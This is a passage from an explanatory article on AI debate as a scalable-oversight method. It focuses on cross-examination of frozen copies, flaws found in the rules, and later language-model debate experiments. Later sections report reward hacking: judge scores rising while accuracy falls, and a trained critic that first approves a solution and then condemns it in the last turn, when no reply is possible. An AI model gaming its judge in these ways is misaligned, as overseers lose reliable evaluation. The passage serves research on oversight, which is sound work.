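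The game can take exponentially long, because each return settles only one answer and a debater who expects to lose can keep forcing the players to go back. The rules therefore rely on good faith. Players should tell each other as much as possible about what they mean, so that surprises are rare, and they shouldn't go back just to stall. Barnes and colleagues thought this was reasonable because good faith only replaces a copying step that a machine could carry out. But good faith also makes the test easier for the honest side, since a dishonest player who has agreed not to abuse the rule isn't using every available trick.

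### A partner who has left the room

The second version uses a person who really doesn't know what happened later. Two teams of two take part. Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside, and they can write notes about what they mean, which the judge doesn't see. Suppose Alice asks Bob in round five about a phrase from round two, and suspects that he has adapted his answer to what has happened since. She can challenge it:

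1. Bob's partner reads the debate and notes up to round two, then answers the same question.
2. Alice's partner reads the whole debate so far and sees both answers without names.
3. Alice's partner guesses which answer came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins the debate.

If Bob says "the ice and the air" because that answer gets him out of trouble in round five, his partner may well say "only the ice". Alice's partner can then see which answer is convenient for Bob and pick the other one. If Bob answers as he would have in round two, the two answers should differ only in wording, and Alice's partner has an even chance of guessing correctly. Bob also has a reason to write clear notes, because his partner has to answer from them.

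Nobody had tested this version when the report came out. Barnes and colleagues expected it to need some fixing, and readers soon found problems.

The first was blind guessing. The rules don't specify a penalty for a wrong guess. Without one, a debater with only a 10% chance of persuading the judge could raise its chance of winning to 55% with a baseless challenge. Three baseless challenges would win 87.5% of the time before the judge decided anything. Even if a wrong guess lost the debate, a challenge would succeed half the time, so a debater who expected less than a 50% chance of persuading the judge should make one. One commenter called this "a fatal flaw" and said that a baseless challenge should have almost no chance of success.

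Repetition would help. If Alice's partner had to pick the right answer from at least eight of ten pairs, guessing would succeed about 5% of the time. A partner who could recognise the right answer 80% of the time would succeed in 68% of challenges. With human partners, this would take either ten questions on which Bob had changed his story or ten people to answer one question, whereas one can run a language model ten times.

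The second problem was that challenges leaked information. A challenge lets Alice's partner read everything that has happened, so a team might make one just to share that information. For example, if Alice has left two conflicting answers open, her partner can read the debate and work out which one to support. Her partner then also knows too much to answer for her if Bob makes a challenge later. If the rules allowed only one challenge per debate, a dishonest team could use it early to prevent the honest team from making one.

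Another commenter worried that Bob's partner, having read up to round two, might guess which claim Alice will attack and give the answer Bob needs. A frozen copy could make the same guess, since restoring it removes its memory of later rounds but leaves its ability to predict them. The guess helps the copy little if the honest debater questions it before choosing an attack, because the debater can then base the attack on the answer. In the team game, Alice has usually attacked by the time the partner is questioned.

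One reader suggested using only yes-or-no questions and letting Alice win outright if Bob and his partner disagree. This removes the guessing, but brings back the earlier problem that honest partners may disagree on obscure questions. Bob and his partner could also agree to say yes to everything. To prevent this, one of them could be asked the question and the other its opposite, so that two yeses would contradict each other. This fails if they can tell which version they received.

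Yes-or-no questions also expose fewer tricks. Suppose Bob says he is thinking of a word, and you try to guess it by asking about its properties. Whenever you get close, he can switch to another word that fits his previous answers. If you asked Bob and his partner whether he has a word in mind, both would say yes. Asking them to name the word would expose the trick, because Bob's notes contain no word for his partner to find.

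By December 2020, the team was describing a simpler version without guessing. A teammate reads the debate up to the statement in question and answers in place of the frozen copy. This avoids the coin toss, but the teammate is still a different person and may disagree with an honest debater for reasons unrelated to the debate.

### What OpenAI reported

Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination "seems to help in practice" and "seems promising in several practical examples". The examples they describe in detail, the iceberg and the primes up to 20, show how a question to a copy would expose an ambiguity, but not how often judges reach the right verdict with and without cross-examination. They published no figure to compare with their 90% target. Since nobody had tried the team game, any human debates behind their remarks must have relied on going back to earlier rounds, or on something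 less formal.

In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (August 2020), Barnes asked for volunteers for a harder test, in which they would play dishonest debaters against trained honest ones. She wanted people who were good at physics, "very good at argumentation and deception", and convinced that some dishonest strategy should win. Honest debaters would earn $30 an hour and ideally train for at least five hours a week over two months or more. The questions were mostly harder puzzles from the early sections of *Thinking Physics*, with a few on probability. Judges recruited through Mechanical Turk would have five minutes to judge the final round.

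The experiment tested the claim that the debater who starts with the better answer should win, as long as they understand why it is better and have practised a little. A small pilot would reveal flaws in the experiment's own rules. If the debate rules held up, the team would recruit more opponents or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

This would have been much stronger evidence than examples the team worked through itself. But the call for volunteers doesn't mention cross-examination, and a good result would have supported the rules as a whole without showing how much any one of them contributed. The team's December update gives no win rates. By then its main concern was obfuscated arguments, a problem cross-examination doesn't solve.

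In 2021, Barnes, who was no longer working on debate, told Filan that cross-examination was the rule she was "most pleased with or excited about". She also said that in one sense the exact rules were "basically totally irrelevant", because the team had changed them mainly to find out which problems were deep and which a better rule could fix. She counted ambiguity among the problems they had probably fixed. A few convincing examples were enough for this purpose, which may be why the team never measured the effect of cross-examination separately.

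Barnes expected the eventual training method to look more like amplification, which splits a question into sub-questions, than like debate. Debate was easier to test with people because it needs only two debaters and a judge. Amplification with 30 sub-questions would need 30 people, each kept unaware of what the others were doing.

### Debates about a text the judge can't see

No published experiment appears to have had language models debate each other and question frozen copies of their opponents. The rewinding tests with handwritten digits come closest, but they used a prover without an opponent, and the computation they checked contained no ambiguous phrases.

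Some experiments, such as those in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let judges question the live debaters. They don't test whether it helps to question a copy that hasn't seen what happened later in the debate.

Most debate experiments with language models test whether debate helps a weaker judge at all. A common method is sandwiching, which *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes as testing whether a non-expert who supervises an AI can reach an expert's level of performance. Repeatable tests of this kind are hard to set up, so researchers often use reading comprehension instead, giving a long text to the debaters but not to the judge.

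*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) uses this method with human and model judges. A tool confirms that the debaters' quotations come from the text. The paper compares the method with consultancy, in which one model argues for a particular answer without an opponent.

Reading comprehension is a poor test of frozen copies because a verified quotation already serves much of the same purpose. Neither debater can change what the passage says after seeing an objection. A debater could still be vague about its own words, but many disputes will be about the passage. In the iceberg debate, by contrast, the debaters had no text to quote that would settle what "displacement" meant.

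In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, two versions of Claude 2 each wrote one argument about a question with two possible answers, without seeing the other's argument. The debaters didn't interact because models in earlier attempts had failed to engage with their opponents and hadn't been coherent enough to debate for several rounds. Training rewarded the argument for the answer that the judge thought more likely, while a second process taught the judge to pick the correct answer.

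After 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions had risen from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that was trained on the same questions but saw only the question and the two answers stayed at about 67%. The gap between the two judges grew from about 6 to 11 percentage points, so the first judge had learned to use the arguments better. But it did not become clearly more accurate when the debaters were stronger, as it would need to for debate to supervise better systems. Each debater also made only one statement, so it had no chance to change its meaning later, which is what a frozen copy is meant to prevent.

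*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first significant improvement in judges' accuracy from training models to win debates. According to the paper, earlier training experiments, including Anthropic's, found no significant improvement. The result supports the original idea of self-play, but it applies to debate as a whole, and cross-examination was not tested separately.

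### Newer experiments and a different kind of cross-examination

More recent experiments use tasks where debaters and judge can all see the whole question, and the debaters' only advantage is greater ability. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested code, logic and maths problems. They found that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above some level of ability. Successful pairs included Claude Opus 4.6 as debater with Opus 4.5 as judge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro as debater with Gemini 3 Flash as judge. If the same is true of cross-examination, a contradiction between copies will help only a judge capable enough to recognise it.

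Training adds the risk that debaters learn to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares debate with training a single model on a judge model's scores. Both methods used maths problems with known answers, so the researchers could check whether higher scores meant higher accuracy. With a single model, the judge's scores kept rising while accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Debate training reduced this problem. The experiment didn't involve frozen copies, so the benefit came from having an opponent. Guan and Hou had less success with prover-estimator debate.

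In experiments at MATS, a research training programme, a model proposed a solution to a maths problem, a copy of the model criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether to accept it. In the main training run, the proposed solutions became more accurate, but the judge also rejected a growing number of correct ones. In the version with a rebuttal, the critic learned to say at first that the solution looked right and then condemn it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

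*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, posted in May 2026, proposes borrowing rules from American school debating. In policy debate, teams of two make long speeches setting out their cases, and an opponent questions each speaker for three minutes right after the speech. The teams then give shorter rebuttal speeches, which can't include new arguments. The post contains no experiment, and its writer found OpenAI's 2020 work on debate only after publishing it.

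A speaker cross-examined right after a speech hasn't heard the reply yet, so this gives some of the same protection as questioning a frozen copy. But the questioner has only three minutes and can't ask more questions once it is clear which phrases matter.

Former competitive debaters who commented on the post doubted that school formats would help much. One, who now works on AI debate, pointed out that a school team has to state its whole case in its opening speeches, whereas the theory of AI debate is about arguments too large to state in full. Several thought these formats were more useful for showing what goes wrong. For example, under pressure to win, many policy debaters now read at about 300 words a minute, and judges' tastes shape how people argue. Another commenter had found that AI debaters, by contrast, agree with their opponents too readily.

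Frozen copies alone might not have stopped the MATS critic either. The proposer could have asked a copy of the critic, frozen after its first statement, whether any step was wrong, and quoted the copy if it answered no. But the critic's first statement was already in the debate, and the judge still believed the condemnation that contradicted it. Cross-examination can produce a contradiction, but this helps only if the judge counts it against the debater. The proposer would also need a turn after the critic's last one to point out the contradiction.

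Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to testing this. The MATS researchers estimated that a training run of 100 steps, with 512 debates per step, cost about $250, or half a cent per debate. At the same prices, having ten copies each reread a debate of typical length and write a 200-character answer would cost about a quarter of a cent, not counting any training on those answers. A useful experiment would compare debates without questions, debates with questions to the live opponent, and debates with questions to frozen copies. The difference between the last two would show how much of the benefit comes from the copy not knowing what happened next.
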